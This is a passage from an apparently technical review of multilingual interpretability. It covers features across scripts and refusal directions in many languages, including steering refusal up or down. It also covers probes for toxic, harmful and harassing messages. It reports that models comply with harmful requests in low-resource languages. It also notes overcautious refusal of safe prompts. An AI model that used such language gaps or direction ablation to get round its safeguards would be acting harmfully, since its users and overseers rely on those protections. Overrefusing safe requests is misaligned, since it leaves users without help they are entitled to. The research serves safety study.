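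*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), an earlier and smaller study, tested 30 Serbian sentences on five Gemma 3 models. The active units for the same sentence in the two scripts overlapped by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Paraphrases in the same script overlapped by about 0.54, so in both studies changing the script disturbed the active units slightly less than rewording did. The gap between the same sentence in two scripts and unrelated sentences was much wider in the largest model (0.65 and 0.21) than in the smallest (0.50 and 0.42).

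The earlier study compared only sets of units, so it could not have found the failures of individual units that appeared later. Its conclusion that features are largely independent of script holds for the sets, but a detector that uses one or two units works only if those particular units respond.

These results are compatible with those for romanized Hindi. Karne counted all active units, including those for meaning, whereas Verma and colleagues counted only units that identify a language. The texts also differed in how natural they were. People write Serbian in both scripts, but the Hindi came from an automatic converter and probably looked unlike anything Hindi speakers type.

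### Family, script, data and tokens

A feature might work in English but fail in Serbian Cyrillic for several reasons. The languages belong to different branches of Indo-European, use different scripts and have very different amounts of training text, and the tokenizer splits them differently. Each explanation has some support.

Language family affects which features languages share, but unevenly. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) finds that models encode languages in a hierarchy, with families at the coarse level and individual languages at the fine level. But *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) reports that Arabic overlapped about as much with French (0.479) as with its relative Hebrew (0.470). The paper attributes such results to the mix of languages in the training text. In a model whose training text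 was 90% English, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found that features overlapped more between Chinese and Arabic (86.6%), which share neither a family nor a script, than between French and German (78.1%).

The evidence that script matters is clearest in tests of factual knowledge. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, gave five models questions about facts that the models' training text probably contained in only one or a few languages. They used regression to separate the effects of script and language family, controlling for each model's reading comprehension in the language of the question. Asking in a language with the same script as the original source raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 to 13 percentage points, while asking in a language from the same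 family had no significant effect.

Part of the difficulty was recognizing names. Supplying the key name in its original script raised accuracy by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the rest. Languages that share a script spell names the same way, but their verbs of wanting usually differ, so script may matter less for wanting than for facts.

Script is also hard to separate from the tokenizer, since languages that share a script can share tokens. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) reports that the overlap between two languages' vocabularies explains a significant part of how well knowledge transfers between them. In Tiny Aya, how finely the tokenizer split words had a slightly negative correlation (−0.16) with the number of active units per token. Gujarati ranked last in units per token but in the middle in units per character, so this result depends on the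 measure.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared models at several points in their training and found that features for particular tokens and languages gradually gave way to more universal ones. A language with little training text may not get that far. Karne's results also fit this explanation based on the amount of data. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and the miss rates are lowest for English and highest for Serbian. He cites an estimate that about 70% of Serbian text is in Latin script, which would explain why Cyrillic did worse. However, his earlier study described the two scripts as about equally common, and he did not know their shares of Gemma's training text, which are what matter here, in either study.

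Studying many languages at once doesn't solve the problem, because the possible explanations tend to be correlated. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) analysed the accuracy of seven models in 63 languages. Family, script, resources and distance from English jointly explained 79% of the differences between languages on tests of understanding and 92% on tests of reasoning. Most of the individual measures had no clear effect, though, because they overlapped so much. The number of tokens per word seemed not to matter on average, but on the reasoning tests its effect in individual models varied by about 6 points in either direction. These are accuracy scores, so they don't show whether any feature was shared.

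A better approach is to compare cases that differ as little as possible. The table lists some candidates. The entries for data are rough because developers rarely publish how much text they used in each language.

| Comparison | Family | Script | Data | Splitting | A gap would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish and Finnish | Different | Same | Similar | Different | Family or splitting |
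| Spanish and Galician | Same | Same | Very different | Fairly similar | Amount of data |
| Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic | Same | Different | Probably different | Different | Anything except family |
| The same, in a model trained on equal amounts of each | Same | Different | Same | Different | Script or splitting |
| One English sentence, split normally and more finely | Same | Same | Same | Different | Splitting |

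Suppose that a feature for wanting works in Spanish but poorly in Galician. The two languages are closely related and share a script, so the cause would probably be the small amount of Galician training text. If the feature worked equally well in both but failed in Cyrillic Serbian, the researcher could split a Latin-script sentence into smaller tokens to see whether that alone caused a similar drop. This test is imperfect because the model rarely processes words split in unusual ways, but no pair of languages differs only in how the tokenizer splits the text.

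### When wanting is a suffix

The grammatical evidence gives some reason to expect that a model could use the same feature for wanting whether a language expresses it with a separate verb or a suffix. Number and tense are often marked by endings, and models share units for them across languages that mark them differently. But those categories appear in almost every sentence, while a suffix for wanting is much rarer, so the predictions that follow should be read as untested.

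A unit that responds mainly to verbs meaning "want" should be active for the Turkish verb but not for the Apurinã suffix, while a unit for the notion itself should be active for both. Japanese is a better language to start with than Apurinã, because models have probably been trained on almost no Apurinã, and a unit could fail to respond to the suffix for lack of data. Japanese has plenty of digital text, and it uses a suffix when people want to do something themselves (*iki-tai*, "I want to go") but a separate word when they want someone else to do it (*itte hoshii*, "I want you to go"). Script and amount of data are therefore much the same for the two forms.

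The two sentences also differ in who acts, so English can serve as a control. The activations below are invented.

| | "I want to go" | "I want you to go" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0 (word) | 3.8 (word) | 0.2 |
| Japanese | 1.5 (suffix) | 3.6 (word) | −2.1 |

In English, the unit hardly distinguishes the two meanings. The much larger drop in Japanese would suggest that the suffix is the problem. But the model may not recognize the suffix until a later token, so the researcher should sum the unit's activity over the whole sentence before drawing that conclusion, as Brinkmann and colleagues did with activations.

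A similar test for permission could use Turkish, which can express permission with a suffix, as in *gelebilirsin* ("you may come"), or with the noun *izin* ("permission"), as in *gelmene izin veriyorum* ("I give you permission to come"). A unit that responded only to the second sentence would be detecting the noun. Responding to both would be more promising, but the suffix also expresses ability, so the unit would still have to stay inactive when *gelebilirsin* means only that the person is able to come.

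## Refusal across languages and language families

Researchers seem to have tested refusal in more languages than any other consent-related feature. Their work is about model refusal, so it doesn't show whether features for described refusal carry over between languages. But it is the best available evidence of how well a direction found in one language works in others, and where it fails.

### Fourteen languages

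Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, built a collection of requests called PolyRefuse by using Google Translate to translate harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. The languages belong to seven families and use seven writing systems. For each language, the researchers computed a refusal direction as a difference in means, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests.

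Before averaging, they removed harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. They found which tokens typically open a refusal in each language, such as "I" in English and "Ich" in German, and added up the probabilities that the model gave those tokens as the start of its reply. If the total is $p$, the refusal score is

$$\ln \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

This is positive when $p$ is above 0.5, and the researchers dropped harmful requests with a negative score.

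The directions from different languages were nearly parallel around the layers where the refusal signal was clearest (about layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, for example). Adding the English, German or Thai direction made three models refuse almost all harmful requests in most of the languages. Thai is unrelated to the other two and has its own script, so the effect isn't limited to similar languages. Yoruba, a West African language, was the main exception. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction lowered compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

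The directions may be parallel partly because they all represent harmful subjects. The requests are the same in all 14 languages, so any difference in subject between the harmful and harmless ones is also the same. The steering results are stronger evidence because they show an effect on the replies.

### What "universal" means here

Wang and colleagues report that a refusal direction taken from one safety-aligned language works in the others. Safety-aligned languages are those in which the model already refuses harmful requests reliably, so the claim doesn't cover every language a model can read.

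The group of safety-aligned languages is loosely defined. The researchers highlight languages in which a model complies with more than 10% of harmful requests, but they count German, Chinese and Thai as safety-aligned even though Qwen2.5 7B complied with 13.5%, 14.9% and 21.0% of such requests in those languages.

To explain why models refuse less outside English, Wang and colleagues measured how well the activations of harmful and harmless requests separate. They used the silhouette score, which for one request is

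$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

For each request, $a$ is the average distance from its activation to the others in its own group, and $b$ is the average distance to those in the other group. The score, averaged over all requests, is near 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. The table shows this average score beside the share of harmful requests each model refused.

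| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, refused | Llama, separation | Gemma 2 9B, refused | Gemma, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.1% | 0.496 | 99.6% | 0.306 |
| German | 96.5% | 0.218 | 98.6% | 0.288 |
| Thai | 90.0% | 0.241 | 95.5% | 0.276 |
| Chinese | 88.1% | 0.227 | 96.9% | 0.283 |
| Yoruba | 17.1% | 0.317 | 43.4% | 0.230 |

English has the highest score for separation between harmful and harmless requests in both models, but the score predicts refusal rates poorly in the other languages. In Llama, Yoruba scores higher than German, although the model refuses far less often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmful Yoruba requests forming a compact group that still lies close to the harmless one.

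A model can have a low silhouette score and still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose that harmful and harmless requests always differ by 3 along one direction, and that any two requests differ by another 4 for unrelated reasons, such as subject and length. Then $a = 4$ and $b = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the silhouette score is only 0.2, about the same as for German in Llama. But a detector that used only the first direction would have an AUROC of 1.0. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that a harmfulness direction still separates harmful from harmless requests in languages where models seldom refuse. Poor separation therefore explains at most part of the low refusal rates in those languages.

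### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in the study that clearly had few digital resources, so its results could have been peculiar to Yoruba. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the tests in Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages. Belarusian is a Slavic language close to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik is a close relative of Persian. On a scale of digital resources from 0 to 5, English is in class 5, Belarusian in class 3, and Bashkir and Tajik in class 1.

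| Language | Harmful requests refused | Separation | Compliance before steering | Compliance with the English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 0.356 | 0.05 | – |
| Belarusian | 75% | 0.169 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Bashkir | 12% | 0.046 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Tajik | 8% | 0.065 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

The results for Belarusian are much like those for the languages in the earlier study. The model refuses less often in Belarusian than in English, but the English direction closes nearly the whole gap. In Bashkir and Tajik, the English direction removes slightly more than half of the compliance. Ivanova describes the effect on Tajik as the weakest, but it is proportionally the same as the effect on Bashkir.

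The steering tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless ones in Bashkir and Tajik, as models often do when steered strongly in English. Compliance here means any reply that isn't a refusal, which could include muddled answers to requests the model could barely parse. In Belarusian, compliance was 24%, but only 16% of harmful requests succeeded. The requests were machine translations, which Ivanova checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. She considers the check least reliable for Bashkir. Bad translations could make harmful requests look harmless, which would lower both the refusal rate and the separation score.

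### Why some directions are weak

A difference in means can capture refusal only if the model often refuses the harmful requests. Suppose a harmful subject adds 3 to an activation along one direction, and refusing adds 10 along a perpendicular one. If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the difference in means is 9.5 along the refusing direction and 3 along the subject direction. If it refuses 8%, the figures are 0.8 and 3. The cosine similarity between the computed direction and the refusing one falls from 0.95 to 0.26, so the computed direction mostly reflects the subject instead of refusal.

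Removing requests that the model doesn't refuse avoids this problem but leaves fewer examples. To find 128 requests that the model refuses at a refusal rate of 8%, a researcher would need about 1,600 harmful requests, nearly twice as many as PolyRefuse has in each language. With fewer examples, accidental differences between the texts affect the average more, and the tokens that open a refusal are harder to identify.

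The measurements fit this account. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with the English one, but the Bashkir direction's cosine similarity with it was about −0.01. When used to weaken refusals, directions from languages with reliable refusals generally worked in other languages too. Those from Bashkir and Tajik mostly had little effect, although the Tajik one clearly affected Belarusian.

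The model may still have a usable refusal signal for Bashkir and Tajik in other layers. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik one around layers 20 to 25. Ivanova takes this to mean that the model represents refusal at a different depth in these languages. That is possible, but similarity to the English direction doesn't show that the signal affects the reply.

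### Does language family explain the pattern?

The model refuses slightly less often in Tajik than in Bashkir, even though Tajik is Indo-European, like English and Belarusian, and Bashkir is Turkic. Belonging to the Indo-European family is therefore not enough for a high refusal rate. Script doesn't explain the difference in refusals between Belarusian and Tajik either, since both use Cyrillic.

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages for a broader comparison and grouped the languages by their share of a large public collection of web pages. High-resource languages each have more than 1% of the pages, medium-resource ones 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource ones less than 0.1%. The table gives refusal rates for harmful requests in languages from three families.

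| Family | Language | Resources | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | English | High | 89.5% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| Indo-European | Persian | Medium | 67.0% | 92.3% | 68.0% |
| Indo-European | Sinhala | Low | 41.4% | 67.0% | 40.9% |
| Afro-Asiatic | Arabic | Medium | 82.5% | 93.5% | 79.7% |
| Afro-Asiatic | Amharic | Low | 4.4% | 72.7% | 9.8% |
| Sino-Tibetan | Chinese | High | 81.3% | 92.1% | 82.0% |
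| Sino-Tibetan | Burmese | Low | 29.5% | 54.9% | 40.2% |

Refusal rates vary widely within each language family. Qwen refuses 82.5% of harmful requests in Arabic but only 4.4% in Amharic, though both languages belong to the Semitic branch of Afro-Asiatic. A language's resource level predicts its refusal rate much better than its family does. In all three models, every low-resource language in the study has a lower refusal rate than every medium-resource one. Rates also differ between models. In Swahili, Qwen refuses 22.9% of harmful requests and Gemma refuses 86.2%.

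The exact rates are less reliable than the ranking. For Qwen2.5 7B in Yoruba, Wang and colleagues report a refusal rate of 26% and Aziz and colleagues report 43.5%, using different automatic judges. Humans disagreed with Aziz and colleagues' judge on 45 of 600 replies, and in 32 of those the judge had wrongly counted a refusal. A high refusal rate can also be misleading. Qwen also refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba requests, so it hardly distinguished them from the harmful ones.

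A closely related language with plenty of data may still help refusals carry over. Belarusian has far less text than Russian but shares its script and much of its vocabulary, which could explain why refusals carry over so well. Tajik is at least as close to Persian, and speakers of the two largely understand each other, but Tajik uses Cyrillic while Persian uses the Arabic script. Qwen2.5 7B refuses 67% of harmful requests in Persian, while the larger Qwen model refuses only 8% in Tajik. The studies used different models and judges, but the gap seems too large for those differences to explain fully.

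Script, tokenization and the amount of Tajik training text could each explain why the model refuses less often in Tajik than in Persian. To separate these causes, a researcher could rewrite the Tajik requests in the Persian alphabet and give them to the same model. If the model then refused about as often as in Persian, the amount of Tajik text would be an unlikely cause. If refusals stayed rare, the cause could be differences in vocabulary or poor translations.

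### A unit that reverses in Japanese

The results so far concern whole directions. A small study of Gemma 2 2B, posted online and apparently not peer-reviewed, examined single SAE units and found much less consistency. Its author translated 200 entries from a safety benchmark into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish, had the model write 30 tokens in reply to each request, and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each reply was a refusal. The author then tested how well each unit's activation predicted that judgment.

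Unit 14018 predicted refusal in English and non-refusal in Japanese. Its coefficients from logistic regression on standardized activations were +0.979 in English and −0.787 in Japanese, so an increase of one standard deviation in its activation multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 2.7 in English and by about 0.46 in Japanese. Dozens of other units also predicted refusal in English, but many did so only weakly or not at all in the other languages.

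Some of that weakening would probably have happened without any change of language, because the author selected and scored the units on the same English requests. The author needed a second set of English requests to tell how much was due to language. The chart of other units left out the non-English results that remained significant, so it can't show how common failures are.

The reversal in Japanese is harder to attribute to luck, but a reader of the post suggested another cause. Japanese refusals often begin politely, so a 30-token limit may cut them off before the model declines, and GPT-4o mini might then label them as non-refusals. Wang and colleagues' list of refusal openings supports part of this explanation, because two of their three models often began Japanese refusals with an apology. Japanese also puts the verb and its negation at the end of the clause, so "cannot" comes late.

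Cutting refusals short at random would weaken the unit's relationship with refusal without reversing it. The relationship reverses only if the unit is more active for refusals the judge misses than for those it catches. Suppose the model gives 50 polite refusals with an activation of 3, 10 blunt ones with an activation of 1, and 40 helpful answers with an activation of 0. If the judge recognizes only the blunt refusals, the average activation is 1 for replies labelled as refusals and 150 / 90 ≈ 1.7 for the rest. The unit would then appear to predict non-refusal, even though it is active only when the model refuses.

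The reader proposed choosing a few typical refusal words in each language and checking whether the unit makes them more likely in English and less likely in Japanese. This would avoid the judge and the length limit. Generating longer replies would be a simpler first step.

The post is also inconsistent about the unit's location, placing it in the final layer in one passage and in layer 12 in another. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so both can't be right. Each layer has its own SAE and its own numbering, so unit 14018 in layer 12 is unrelated to unit 14018 in the final layer. Anyone repeating the test would have to try both.

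### How a direction can transfer when its parts do not

Even if the reversal is real, it needn't contradict the results for whole directions. An SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of unit directions, so a difference in means is approximately a sum of the same kind:

$$d \approx \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_{i,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_{i,\text{harmless}}\right) w_i$$

Here $\bar{f}_i$ is the average strength of unit $i$ on each group of requests and $w_i$ is its direction. Suppose 100 units with perpendicular directions each contribute 1 in English, but ten of them contribute −1 in Japanese. The two refusal directions have a cosine similarity of (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.8. A researcher who tested only one of those ten units would see a complete reversal, even though the whole directions closely agree.

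The arithmetic shows that both findings can be true, but not that this is what happens in Gemma. That would require refusal to depend on many units. There is some support for this in English, where Joad and colleagues found hundreds of units that ranked highly for every category of refusal, though the real number is probably smaller.

Different languages might also use different units with similar directions. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, tested this in eight languages. For each language and layer, they found the five units most closely associated with harmful replies and the five most closely associated with harmless ones, which include refusals. To compare two sets of five, $A$ and $B$, they matched each unit in the first with its nearest neighbour in the second and averaged the cosine similarities:

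$$\text{similarity}(A, B) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i \in A} \max_{j \in B} \cos(w_i, w_j)$$

A unit that appears in both sets counts as 1, so the score mixes shared units with similar ones. The published figures are enough to separate the two for Vietnamese and Chinese at layer 19.

| Model | Overlap (Jaccard) | Shared units | Similarity | Average similarity of the other units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | 0 of 5 | 0.028 | 0.03 |
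| Gemma 2 9B | 0.111 | 1 of 5 | 0.223 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.428 | 3 of 5 | 0.809 | 0.52 |

In Qwen, the two units that differ have fairly similar directions. In Llama and Gemma, the units that differ are almost perpendicular, so this explanation has little support in those two models, at least for these two languages and this layer.

English is the hardest case to explain. In the late layers of all three models, its top units were the least similar to those of other languages, and in Llama the similarity never exceeded 0.091. Yet Wang and colleagues found that the English refusal direction works well in other languages in the same three models, so the top five units can't account for the transfer. The transfer may depend on many weaker units, or on the middle layers, where Upadhyaya and Sikdar found more sharing between languages in Llama and Gemma. They do not determine why the models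 differ.

Two other studies suggest that some languages use shared parts of the model less. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, found that languages with fewer safety neurons in common with English had weaker refusals, although the shared neurons made up less than 0.3% of the total. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAE activations in Gemma 2 2B were up to 26% weaker in lower-resource languages, with the largest gap at layer 6. Weaker activation could explain why a unit predicts refusal less well outside English, but not why the sign of its association with refusal would change.

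Adding the English refusal direction to a Tajik request shows that the later layers respond to that signal, but not that a harmful Tajik request produces it by itself. The low refusal rate suggests that such requests often produce too little of it. A direction can therefore work for steering in a new language but be unreliable for detection there, especially with a threshold chosen in English.

A direct test could collect full-length replies from Gemma 2 2B in English and Japanese, compute the refusal direction for each language at the same layer, and list how much each SAE unit contributes to each direction. If unit 14018 changed sign while the directions stayed nearly parallel, that would support the many-units explanation. If the unit no longer changed sign, the 30-token limit probably caused the earlier change.

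## Detecting harassment and toxic language with internal features

A moderation tool sorts messages between people into those to flag and those to leave alone. A direction that reliably makes a chatbot refuse is useful for this only if scores along it also separate the two groups. The best multilingual evidence on detectors that use internal features concerns toxic language and harmful requests, which both differ from harassment.

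Toxicity depends on wording, such as insults and swearing. Harassment is unwanted conduct towards a particular person, and it often depends on who is writing, how often, and whether the other person has asked them to stop. A harmful request asks for help with something dangerous or wrong. These invented messages show how one label can apply without the others.

| Message | Toxic | Harassment | Harmful request |
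|---|---|---|---|
| A film fan to a friend: "The ending was complete crap" | Arguably | No | No |
| A man to a woman who has blocked him twice: "You looked lovely on the bus today" | No | Yes | No |
| A man to the same colleague every morning: "Still here, you useless idiot?" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A user to a chatbot: "How can I read my ex's messages without her knowing?" | No | No | Yes |

A perfect toxicity detector would miss the second message.

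### From activations to a flag

The model computes an activation for every token, but a moderator needs one decision per message. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, a set of SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, used a very simple rule. A unit fires on a text if it is active on at least one token. For each language, the researchers took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and ranked the units at each layer by

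$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

A unit that fires on 1,700 of the toxic texts and 100 of the clean ones has $\Delta = 0.85 - 0.05 = 0.80$. The detector flags a new text if any of the top few units fires, so a moderator can see which unit and which token caused the flag.

Under this rule, each added unit can raise the false alarm rate. If ten units each fired independently on 1% of clean texts, the detector would flag $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$ of them. This may be why the researchers gained little from using more than a few units.

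Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used every unit instead. They summed each unit's activations over the whole text and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1, and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression on these ones and zeros. This lets some units count as evidence against toxicity, but the decision is harder to trace because it depends on thousands of weights.

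A probe applies its weights directly to the model's activations, without an SAE. It can use the last token's activation, or an average or maximum over all tokens. The choice could matter for detecting harassment, since averaging might hide one threatening sentence in a long, friendly message.

### Toxicity in five languages

Gallifant and colleagues tested their method on Gemma 2 9B with texts in English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. (They list French instead of German when describing the data, but their results are for German.) They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic texts that the detector flags):

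$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The last column of the table gives the Jaccard overlap between the 20 most important units for each language and for English.

| Language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Using English translations | Overlap with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.969 | – | – | – |
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.237 |
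| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.708 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.593 | 0.061 |

Training on the test language beat transfer from English every time, by between 9 and 26 points. A classifier trained on Chinese reached 0.856 with the same model and SAEs, so the activations contained information about toxicity that the English classifier missed. Failure to transfer therefore does not prove that the model lacks the concept.

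Translating the texts into English made almost no difference. If the only problem were that the model represents Chinese differently, translation should have helped. The Chinese texts may be toxic in different ways from the English ones, the annotators may have applied a different standard, or the translator may have softened the insults. A better multilingual model would not fix any of these problems.

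Overlap and transfer rank the four languages in the same order. Russian and English shared about eight of their top 20 units (an overlap of 0.237), while Chinese and English shared only about two. Language family predicts the order poorly. German is the closest relative of English in the table, but it scores well below Russian and Spanish.

The SAE features usually did better than a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words. In the multilingual tests, they had almost no advantage over a probe on the raw activations (0.794 against 0.792 at the best layer). Gallifant and colleagues deliberately left out fine-tuned text classifiers, which a moderation team would probably try first. The main argument for SAE features here is that people can inspect them.

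### The same dataset in thirteen languages

The Qwen Team tested Qwen3 1.7B and 8B on 13 of the languages in the same toxicity dataset. In English, the rule based on a few units reached an F1 above 0.90 in both models. Half of the test texts were toxic, so flagging every text would have given an F1 of 0.67.

The researchers then compared the top ten units for each pair of languages. The lists partly overlapped, most in the middle layers and between European languages. When applied to other languages without choosing new ones, the English units worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Transfer was better and more even in the larger model. Combining single units from several layers tended to help most in the harder languages.

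*Qwen-Scope* attributes the weaker transfer to linguistic distance. That fits the broad pattern, but some of the distant languages also have very little digital text. The rule kept about 99% of its performance when only a tenth of the labelled texts were used. Together with the gap between native and English training in the five-language study, this suggests that labelling a few hundred texts in the target language may be a better use of effort than improving transfer from English.

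### Lost signal or wrong threshold?

Unlike toxicity studies, which examine how a text is worded, research on harmful requests tests whether a model recognizes what the user wants. Researchers in this area disagree about what goes wrong in low-resource languages.

Aziz and colleagues measured an average refusal rate of 43.9% in low-resource languages, compared with 87.9% in high-resource ones. The models could be failing to detect the harm, or detecting it and answering anyway. To test this, the researchers computed one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models seldom refused.

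Harmful requests in low-resource languages got lower scores on average, so a threshold chosen in high-resource languages would miss many of them. Aziz and colleagues chose a new threshold for each language from a few labelled examples. One or two harmful and one or two harmless requests were often enough to improve F1. For Gemma, a classifier also trained on one low-resource language worked about as well on the others (0.908) as on that language (0.912). For Llama, it scored 0.628 on the others and 0.804 on that language, so recalibration doesn't transfer across languages equally well in every model.

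On this account, the signal is present but the threshold is wrong. Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that some cases may need more than a new threshold because the separation is weak. But their harmless requests were plainly harmless, so a score could separate them from harmful ones by detecting dangerous-sounding words.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Balani and Panda (2026) tested this possibility in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* by training probes only on English requests and applying them to machine translations in nine languages. In the easy condition, the harmful requests came from the AdvBench benchmark and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Length alone separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.688. In the hard condition, both groups came from XSTest, where length was little better than guessing (0.534). The table shows the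 probes' AUROC in Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B for English and six of the nine languages.

| Language | Family | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | Indo-European | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | Indo-European | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
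| Amharic | Afro-Asiatic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |
| Swahili | Niger-Congo | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Telugu | Dravidian | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |

Because these are drops in AUROC, changing the threshold can't fix them. In Amharic, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen runs from 0.496 to 0.601, which includes 0.5, the score for random guessing.

Balani and Panda incorrectly describe XSTest's 200 contrast prompts as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. According to *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the contrast prompts are unsafe, and the benchmark has 250 other prompts that are safe but resemble unsafe ones. Most of the contrasts are small edits of a safe prompt. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. Balani and Panda used the 200 prompts as their harmful group and the 250 as their harmless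 group, so the mistake seems to be in their description, not their labels.

XSTest is a hard test because chatbots, as well as probes, mistake its safe prompts for unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. It refused 24 of the 25 that put a dangerous-sounding act in a safe setting such as a video game. The researchers attribute these refusals to models being too sensitive to particular words.

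A larger problem is that the harmful requests also changed between the two conditions, from AdvBench to XSTest. XSTest's harmful requests may be harder to recognise in translation, which could explain some of the drop. A cleaner test would keep the harmful requests fixed and change only the harmless ones.

Translation is another possible cause. Balani and Panda translated their hard prompts back into English and measured how closely the characters matched the originals, using chrF. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Generally bad translation is therefore an unlikely explanation. But many XSTest prompts depend on double meanings, as in "kill time" or "smash an exam". A translator that renders "kill time" word for word may produce nonsense, or something violent, in Telugu, and the phrase may still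 come back into English intact. This makes back-translation a weak check on the prompts that matter most here.

The most important gap is that Balani and Panda trained probes only in English. Their results show only that the English probe's direction stops working, but they conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades. The Chinese toxicity result shows how different those two claims can be. A probe trained and tested on hard Amharic prompts would show whether the information is missing.

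For now, the hard-negative study gives good reason to doubt that a new threshold is enough, but it doesn't show that low-resource languages lack the signal. Either way, someone who has only an English probe would find that it flags harmless Amharic messages almost as readily as harmful ones.

### Arabic and Amharic

Arabic and Amharic are both Semitic, but on the hard prompts in Qwen, the feature's AUROC stayed at 0.961 in Arabic and fell to 0.561 in Amharic. A feature that followed language family should work about equally well in both. Swahili and Telugu, which are unrelated to each other and to English, had almost identical drops. Amharic was also harder than Arabic in the Qwen Team's toxicity tests.

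The comparison shows that language family alone can't explain the drops in AUROC, but it doesn't identify the cause. Amharic is written in its own script and has far less digital text than Arabic. It also had the lowest translation score of the nine languages (55.5, against 67.7 for Arabic), and the tokenizer splits its words finely. Across the nine languages, a lower resource tier went with a larger drop even after Balani and Panda accounted for translation quality. Once they also accounted for how finely the tokenizer splits words, neither factor had a statistically significant independent effect. Splitting alone probably doesn't explain the drops, since Qwen's tokenizer splits Hindi as finely as Amharic and Hindi's AUROC fell by only 0.069.

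### Figurative threats and reported ones

A harassment detector must also determine whether a message is literal and whom it concerns. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) examined a similar problem in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, using probes to identify English posts about self-harm. They tested four small models on two datasets. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82 on the first dataset and 0.92 to 0.97 on the second. The dataset mattered more than the model, and the researchers suggest that the first dataset contains more figurative language and the second has cleaner labels.

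On the first dataset, the probes mostly missed posts that were figurative, referred to pop culture or discussed legal cases and news. Their false alarms were mainly posts by mental health campaigners, posts that opened with a content warning, and descriptions of somebody else's crisis. These posts use the vocabulary of distress, but the writer isn't in distress.

An employee asking a friend for advice might write "My manager keeps texting me at night and says I'll regret ignoring him". A harassment detector that responds to threatening words might flag her message, even though she is the target of the threat. It might also miss the manager's own text if he wrote only "Shame if your contract didn't get renewed". Flagging the victim's account is arguably the worse error, since a platform could end up silencing the person it meant to protect.

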